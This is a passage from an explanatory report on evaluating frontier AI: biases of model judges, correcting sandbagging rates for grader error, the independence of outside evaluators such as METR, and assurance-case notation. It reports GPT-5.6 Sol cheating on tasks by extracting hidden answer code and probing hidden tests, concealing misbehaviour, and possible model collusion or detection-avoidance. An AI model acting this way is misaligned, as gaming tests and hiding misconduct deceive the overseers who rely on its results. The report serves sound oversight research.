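A judge's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct and kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. On safety, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence but unreliable on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Sandbagging and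 quiet sabotage seem closer to bad financial advice than to violence, since the text can look harmless line by line.

Changing the judge can change the reported failure rate even if the evaluated model stays the same. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) gave three judges the same prompt and the same 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 30.8% of the turns that involved a crisis as failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 9.7%. A developer that switched from Sonnet to Gemini between two system cards would appear to have cut failures by about two thirds.

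A psychologist's ratings suggest that Gemini was too lenient. On a scale from 0 to 5, it scored the handling of crises 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did. That is only one person's opinion, and the psychologist helped design the rubric. The judges agreed much better on the yes-or-no question of whether a crisis was present, so judges may be more dependable on narrower questions.

### Order, family and style

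Judges that compare two answers often prefer one because of its position. Awuni and colleagues showed judges from four families of open models each pair of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Random indecision could explain reversals in at most half of the pairs, so the order must have influenced the judges to some extent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges had an average error of 31.4% after a swap.

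The size of position bias depends on the task as well as the judge. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer at a rate 4 percentage points from an even split. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on a different set of texts, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. The model picked whichever answer came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one. The two studies measure position bias differently, but a developer cannot assume that a low figure from one task holds for another.

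Swapping the order of the answers reveals a judge's position bias, but repeating the test in the same order does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues reran it, although it had one of the strongest position biases of the 21 models. Graders that score one transcript at a time, as in most sandbagging checks, avoid this bias.

Model judges do not avoid favouritism towards related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The gap was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. The bias shrank slightly when the judges were shown the models' names, so it seems to come from something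 in the text of the answers.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so it is important to compare how different judges rate the same answer. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also put Opus 5 first overall. Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families can be misleading. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked unbiased. This mostly reflected the quality of the answers, as Qwen's were the best and Yi's the worst. When they compared different judges on the same family's answers, both Qwen and Yi showed a bias of 7.6 points.

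Familiarity may explain much of the effect. In that study, text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per word, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the measured bias by 61%, though this does not prove that predictability caused the bias.

A model acting as judge can favor its own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked model judges whether code would pass specific tests, then checked the verdicts with a program. GPT-5 wrongly passed code that failed a test about 20 times as often when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. It was also the most accurate judge in that experiment, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its overall accuracy would have hidden the bias.

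Family bias matters most in safety documents when a developer uses its own model to compare its products with a competitor's. If the same judge scores an older and a newer model from one family, some of the favouritism should cancel out. These experiments also measured answer quality, and a judge that overrates its own family's medical advice may not overlook its family's misconduct. In the Keemans' study, the GPT and Claude judges were slightly harsher on their own companies' messages. The Gemini judge scored its own company's messages 0.99 points higher than the other judges did, but the published averages imply that it also scored other companies' messages about 0.6 points higher.

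Judges also respond to superficial features of the text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer medical answers may also be more complete, so this doesn't prove that judges reward padding. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges.

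Two studies from March 2025 tested models as judges of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, a polite stock opening with no bearing on safety shifted the verdicts of five out of eleven judges by more than 10%. In *Know Thy Judge*, rewriting harmful replies in a different style raised one judge's rate of missed harm by 24 percentage points, though the change made virtually no difference to human readers. Those judges are now old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. The results are still a reason to test a judge on the kind of writing the evaluated model produces, especially after training has changed its style.

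The usual remedy is to use several judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it. Averaging scores is riskier because one lenient judge raises the average on the transcripts that the others score as failures. A panel also helps less if its members make the same mistakes.

### Correcting the rate

If a developer knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the reported percentage. It needs two numbers:

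- Sensitivity is the share of bad transcripts that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of good transcripts that the judge leaves unflagged.

Flags come from bad transcripts that the judge caught and good transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

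Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models used as judges and add a confidence interval. The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which means the judge does better than chance.

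Suppose a grader flags 3% of the imaginary model M's transcripts for sandbagging, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. The top of the fraction is 0.03 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.01, and the bottom is 0.70 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.68. The true rate is therefore about 1.5%, half the flagged rate. In 10,000 transcripts, the numbers would look like this:

| | Sandbagging | No sandbagging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
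| Flagged | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 9,656 | 9,700 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

About two thirds of the flags are false, even though the judge correctly clears 98% of honest transcripts. Honest transcripts are so common that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the sandbagging transcripts it catches. A flag is still strong evidence, because the judge flags 70% of sandbagging transcripts and only 2% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 35. But a flag raises the probability of sandbagging only from 1.5% to about 34%.

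When misconduct is rare, a small change in the grader's specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. The corrected rate would be zero if the specificity were 97%, and 2.9% if it were 99%. Distinguishing between those two specificities takes many human labels. If the grader scored 1,000 transcripts, and people had separately labelled 200 honest and 50 sandbagging ones to measure its errors, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the corrected rate would run from zero to about 4.6%.

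Lee and colleagues also give a condition for when this method beats using the human labels alone. By that condition, if a judge is right 98% of the time on both good and bad transcripts, the correction gives a less precise estimate than a random sample of human labels whenever the true rate is below about 2%. For rare misconduct, a judge is therefore more useful for finding cases than for measuring how common they are. People who read 300 random transcripts of M would find four or five cases of sandbagging, while people who read the 300 flagged ones would find 103.

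Reading every flagged transcript also makes the estimate more reliable, because the developer no longer needs to know the specificity. It can divide the 103 confirmed cases by the sensitivity of 70% to get 147. But it still needs to know the sensitivity, which is harder to measure. Only 44 of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts contain sandbagging, so a random check of 200 would find about one.

### When the judge was validated on easier cases

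Because missed cases are hard to find, developers may measure sensitivity on transcripts they already know are bad, such as those from a model told to misbehave. Such examples can be more obvious than real misconduct. If M's grader caught 70% of the staged cases but would catch only 30% of the real ones, a flagged rate of 3% would correspond to a true rate of 3.6%, more than double the estimate of 1.5%.

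In Wang and Gao's results, GLM-5.2 caught 88% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection of mostly short records. It caught 31% in MCPHunt, where agents move data between connected services and the records are typically four times as long. Its specificity, calculated from the published figures, was about 99% on R-Judge and 98% on MCPHunt, so a check for false alarms would have shown little change.

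Suppose a developer had validated GLM-5.2 as a judge on R-Judge and then used it on MCPHunt. It flagged about 8.1% of the MCPHunt records for which it gave a verdict. Correcting that figure with the error rates from R-Judge gives an estimate of 8.4%, but the actual rate among those records was about 21%. The correction would have made the estimate look rigorous even though it was less than half the actual rate.

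A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

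This happened because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the correction divides by this value, so a small value magnifies any error. A method that used separate human labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points. Fiedler concludes that it is sensible to make a weaker claim when a judge is this poor. A developer that corrects its new model's misconduct rate with error rates from the previous model runs the same risk, particularly if the new model misbehaves more subtly.

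### The scan of Anthropic's training environments

Sometimes a judge returns no verdict. In Wang and Gao's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a valid answer for only 151 of the 500 records in one collection, and was 98.7% accurate on those. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that refused to score some texts on safety grounds, mainly ones about criminal law. Missing verdicts can therefore cluster in the material a safety team most needs to examine.

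Anthropic had a small version of this problem when it checked how it had trained Opus 4.6. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are tasks with a scoring function that determines what the model is rewarded for. If an environment rewards gaining power or control, the model might learn to seek them elsewhere. Anthropic argued in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that its training did not provide significant incentives towards dangerous goals. Part of its evidence came from a language model that scanned the environments and estimated how much each one encouraged power-seeking or large-scale attempts to reshape the world.

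METR at first classed the lack of information about these incentives as a significant issue. Anthropic then privately shared more about the scan's results, the human review and some additional scans, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. Anthropic also told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments.

The 4% of environments that were not scanned could matter if they were unusual. Suppose that 1% of the scanned environments rewarded power-seeking but 25% of the unscanned ones did. The overall rate would then be about 2%, twice what the scan showed. Anthropic's staff did what METR calls a "basic human review" and found that the unscanned environments did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR wrote that this substantially reduced its uncertainty.

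The review of the missing 4% could not show whether the model had judged the other 96% correctly. METR's further requests were mostly about that. It wanted the scanning prompt to include a more explicit question about the incentives the scoring function created, since a harmless-looking task can still have a scoring function that rewards the wrong thing. It recommended deliberately looking for weaknesses in the scanning process. For important reviews like this one, it also recommended using several different language models and, ideally, having people verify their judgments, because a single model might miss something important or collude with the model under review.

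### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge a percentage from a model grader only if the report explains how the grader worked. The STREAM standard already asks for some of this in chemical and biological tests, and the same should apply to tests of alignment and to monitors. A useful disclosure would include:

- the judge's name and exact version, and whether it belongs to the same family as the evaluated model;
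- the prompt, the scale and the cut-off for a flag;
- the set of transcripts used to validate the judge, including who labelled them, which model produced them and whether the misconduct was staged;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that set, with confidence intervals, and whether the headline figure has been corrected for them;
- the number of transcripts without a valid verdict, and what the developer did about them;
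- the number of flagged and unflagged transcripts that people read, and how often they disagreed with the judge.

Developers have a good reason to keep some monitor prompts private, because a published prompt could help someone get around the monitor. They can instead show the prompt to an outside reviewer and publish the monitor's error rates. Prompts for grading finished tests are usually less sensitive, though a developer may want to keep them out of future training data.

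For M, the developer could report all of this briefly: "A grader from another company flagged 300 of 10,000 transcripts. Staff read all 300 and confirmed 103. They also read 500 unflagged transcripts and found two more cases. The grader caught 70% of 200 staged examples, which were probably easier to spot than real ones." A reader could then estimate from the 500 extra readings that the grader missed about 39 cases among the 9,700 unflagged transcripts. That is close to the 44 implied by the staged examples, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

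## How independent is an external evaluation?

A developer can bring in an outside tester to answer doubts about its own statements and about graders from its own model family. "External" means only that the tester works for someone else. The developer may still have chosen the question, prepared the model, supplied part of the evidence and approved the text. Even so, readers tend to treat the result as the strongest evidence in a system card, because the tester neither built nor sells the model.

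### The parts of independence

Whoever chooses the question decides which risks an external evaluation can find. If a developer asks a laboratory only whether a model helps with chemical weapons, the developer will learn nothing about sabotage, however honest the laboratory is.

Whoever builds the test decides what counts as a failure. An outside tester also has to keep the test secret from the developer, which could otherwise train on the questions, even by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy for this reason, and that developers need it to protect their own secrets.

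The developer almost always supplies the model. The tester has to trust that it is the version customers will use or, if the test calls for a model without safeguards, that the developer has removed them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

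Someone other than the tester may interpret the results of an external evaluation. For example, Anthropic gave a one-line account of METR's testing of Mythos 5.

An external evaluator's independence depends partly on its funding. METR relies mainly on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses a significant number of free tokens from those companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A commercial testing firm under contract to the developer is less independent, because it may want another contract.

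Finally, someone may be able to stop publication. Before writing the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

External testers rarely have both freedom from the developer's control and inside information about the model. METR lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and describes 12 of them as partnerships with a developer. The three without company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR could test those models without permission, but it had no developer to ask about their training.

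### Repeating a test, replacing it or joining the staff

"External evaluation" covers several kinds of work. Suppose the developer of a model, M, reports that M failed most of 500 laboratory-planning tasks, and hires an outsider to check.

The outsider could run the same 500 tasks again. This would catch a scoring mistake, a lucky run or a false report, but not a fault in the tasks. If M deliberately underperformed the first time, it would probably do so again, so the rerun could miss that too.

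An outsider who designs a different test can find faults that repeating the original would miss. OpenAI describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. But when the tests differ, conflicting results are harder to interpret. If a model does badly on the old test and well on the new one, the old test may have been too hard, the new one may have been too easy, or the model may have used more of its ability on the new one.

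The outsider could also join the developer's staff temporarily, reading training records, talking to engineers and using internal tools. Only this kind of work can show whether training gave M a reason to hold back. But the outsider would see the company largely through its own records and dashboards, and may come to share its assumptions. A company could also use outsiders as extra staff for work it needed to do anyway, which may improve safety without giving the public independent evidence.

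Reviewing a developer's written argument is more limited than any of these. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that the public could not see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is enough to find a bad inference, as METR did with the staff survey, but most of the facts came from Anthropic.

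### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is a good case to examine because METR disclosed so much about it. METR used its own test, a set of software tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The test's main result is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

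To get the number, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model's chance of success is one half. If the model succeeds at nearly all of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to fit the curve precisely, and the estimate of h can be far longer than any task in the set.

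Sol's cheating complicated the evaluation. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included exploits designed to reveal a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

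The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range where METR trusts the test |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs, because each treats cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the four attempts. Its 50% time horizon can therefore be below, above or exactly 16 hours, depending on which rule the tester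 uses.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

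METR's standard method produces the lowest of the three figures, the one a developer would prefer when arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous. METR published all three and said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It also said that the wording of its prompts and instructions may affect how often models cheat, so another tester might have seen a different amount of cheating.

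METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore thought that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Its own test could not settle this, so METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An external evaluator drew the conclusion, but part of the evidence came from the developer.

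METR's view of Sol's alignment depended even more on OpenAI. METR had concentrated on capability, and what it knew about misconduct came from its own observations and from incidents that OpenAI reported to it. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found the reporting of this reassuring in one respect, because a company that notices and reports such things would probably notice worse ones. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that an ordinary test before release cannot establish whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

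Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, a separate outside source, lists a July 2026 assessment of Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

### OpenAI's right to review the report

The parts of independence come out as follows for METR's evaluation of Sol.

| Part | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Question | METR chose to focus on capability, but one conclusion uses a threshold that OpenAI defined |
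| Test | METR |
| Model and tools | OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a setup guide for its Codex software |
| Interpretation | METR, partly from OpenAI's benchmark scores and incident reports |
| Payment | METR accepts no compensation, but uses free access and tokens |
| Publication | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |

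For the evaluation in the last row, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was a check for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but it wrote that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

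A right to block publication weakens some inferences much more than others. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in 70% of dangerous models and, mistakenly, in 10% of safe ones.

| What the public sees | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable report from an evaluator that writes what it found | 90% | 30% | 3 |
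| A favourable report from an evaluator that softens half of its bad findings to get approval | 95% | 65% | About 1.5 |
| No unfavourable report, when the developer blocks 80% of them | 98% | 86% | About 1.1 |

A veto doesn't affect the first row, because no developer would block a favourable report. If METR's account of the review is accurate, its evaluation of Sol belongs in that row. The veto most misleads readers who treat silence as evidence, for example by assuming that a model must be safe because no outside evaluator has called it dangerous. The case in the middle row is the hardest to detect, since an evaluator may soften its wording without being asked.

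### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Other company leaders also called for embedded evaluators. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

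The signatories set five conditions. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

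Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By contrast, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

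Both measures would have drawbacks. An engineer may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who has seen only one company has nothing to compare it with. The fear of leaks is reasonable, though. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

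Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November and announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | The letter's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six METR staff | Within an agreed scope for each assessor | Equal to that of highly privileged employees |
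| Choice of evaluator | The company | The company | The company, but it should embed several organisations |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently | Full editorial control |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Only to protect intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security or public safety |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the letter on access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace as well as internal tools. OpenAI did better on variety, giving that level of access to four organisations, compared with Anthropic's one. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought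 control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators.

OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, while the letter calls for a time limit on the redaction process. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a finding published two months after a release can no longer affect the decision to release, even if nothing was removed from it.

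The letter is more permissive about money than METR is. It allows an ordinary fee but rules out significant other business with the company and payment that depends on the findings. The restriction on other business could matter for a large consultancy, whose clients may be paying it to help them adopt the same models.

Some signatories, including METR staff and the chief executive of Transluce, work for organisations that had an interest in the outcome, though they all signed in a personal capacity. Their conditions are sensible, but evaluators benefit from rules that require companies to use more evaluators.

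METR's published work did not yet fully reflect these terms in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### What Anthropic removed in November

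On 5 November 2026, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the letter would allow. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

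Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

Readers can see from this where the gaps are, which they can't with most system cards, but they still cannot check the reasoning. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, a trusted summary would have been nearly as good as the original. Another expert might have interpreted this evidence differently, but outside experts cannot see what was redacted.

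The letter's conditions might not have prevented this. A company can plausibly argue that almost anything useful to a competitor is intellectual property, and evidence about how fast AI is improving AI is useful to competitors. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings who said, more generally, that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

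Access did produce findings, however. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than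 "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, which it privately thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Neither testing the finished model nor carefully reading the public report could have revealed this.

### Levels of assurance for audits

Outside evaluations differ so much that a short label for how much each one checked would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how far the auditor has to rely on the company's word, so a company can get a good or bad result at any level. The last column of the table illustrates the scheme by applying it to the claim that M does not sandbag.

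| Level | What the auditor's conclusion rests on | Feasibility | Possible evidence about M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely on information from the company, and mainly about one system | The best of current practice | Tests of M with and without safeguards, plus the developer's account of its training |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Training records and staff interviews that check the developer's account |
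| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | The auditor's own search for training runs that the developer did not mention |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Proof that the records are complete and that nobody altered M before the test |

METR's evaluation of Sol looks like AAL-1, since it concerned one model and relied on OpenAI's account of several important facts. The November assessment of Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. METR could not have ruled out determined deception in either case. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, so for some time most outside evidence would still depend heavily on developers' honesty.

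They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, observe a cooling-off period when moving between the industry and audit work, and use standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly firm. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an audit of M would lapse if the developer retrained M.

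The levels measure how much the auditor has seen, but the public may see far less. Under the proposal, boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. A level therefore shows outside readers how well placed the auditor was to judge, but they still have to decide whether to trust the auditor's judgment.

### Access is not evidence

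*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states one objection to the new arrangements in its title. A developer's statement that "METR had employee-like access to our systems" is evidence about METR's working conditions, not about the developer's model. Evaluators with good access can still ask the wrong questions or misread what they find. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

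Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify. Cotra proposes that outside investigators instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would then have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could form their own judgments on hard scientific questions.

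Cotra sees other benefits in publishing the evidence. Companies could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Scientists with no stake in the industry could join the discussion about standards. The public could also tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to hire an overly friendly one.

Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible. In METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the investigators published their methodology but not their prompts or code. METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell well short of this standard because of Anthropic's decisions, not METR's. The objection is therefore right about what a reader can use. Evaluators need access to gather some kinds of evidence, but the public gets that evidence only when the evaluators can publish what they found.

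### Depending on the developer's goodwill

A harsher criticism is that evaluators cannot act as a check on companies that can dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

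Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. A bank cannot send its regulator away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. Anthropic has already released Mythos 5.1 without testing by the UK institute, which shows that access is optional. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

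METR's funding gives it some protection. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing one company's cooperation. But it would lose the access that makes its work valuable, which donors cannot replace. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. A team that works on Anthropic's premises with Anthropic's equipment meets the financial criterion more easily than the operational one.

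METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic suggests that it isn't just trying to please the company. In May it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. But in both cases METR agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows whether these arrangements would work as well if an evaluator found a model too dangerous to release, when the company would have far more to lose from publication.

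Laws such as Illinois's audit requirement can force a company to be audited. Until they apply, a company could make its goodwill easier to judge by announcing every outside evaluation when it begins, with its scope and planned publication date. If the company later ended an evaluation early or blocked the report, the public would at least know that a result was missing.

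## How do assurance-case methods record the source of evidence?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol combined METR's own tests with benchmark scores from OpenAI, and readers can tell them apart only because METR's text explains which is which. Safety engineers in older industries call an argument and its supporting evidence an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. They often draw the argument as a diagram as well as writing it out, with a separate shape for each claim and each item of evidence. The author can note the source on each shape, but the two main notations don't require it.

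### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) contains the current rules. In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short description of how smaller goals support a larger one. A circle holds a solution, which refers to an item of evidence. Authors can also attach context, assumptions and justifications.

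Part of the argument about the imaginary model M might look like this:

- Goal: M did not hold back enough to change its test scores.
  - Goal: M scores the same whether or not a high score would delay its release.
    - Solution: incentive test report
  - Goal: M's transcripts contain very little sandbagging.
    - Solution: transcript grading report

Suppose a government institute wrote the first report, and the developer wrote the second based on a judge model's verdicts. The diagram shows both as identical circles. Under the standard, a solution makes no claim and contains only a noun phrase that identifies the evidence. An author may name the source, as in "the institute's incentive test report", but the notation doesn't require it.

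In GSN, an oval marked with an A, for "assumption", represents a statement that the author has chosen not to support. A developer's bare statement that it never rewarded M for underperforming belongs in this category. But if the developer puts that statement in an internal memo and cites the memo, the statement becomes a solution and looks like evidence.

The standard offers two better places to record a source. The first is an "evidence assertion", the working group's term for a goal that sits directly above a solution and describes the evidence rather than the system. For M, it could read "The developer's grader flagged 300 of 10,000 transcripts."

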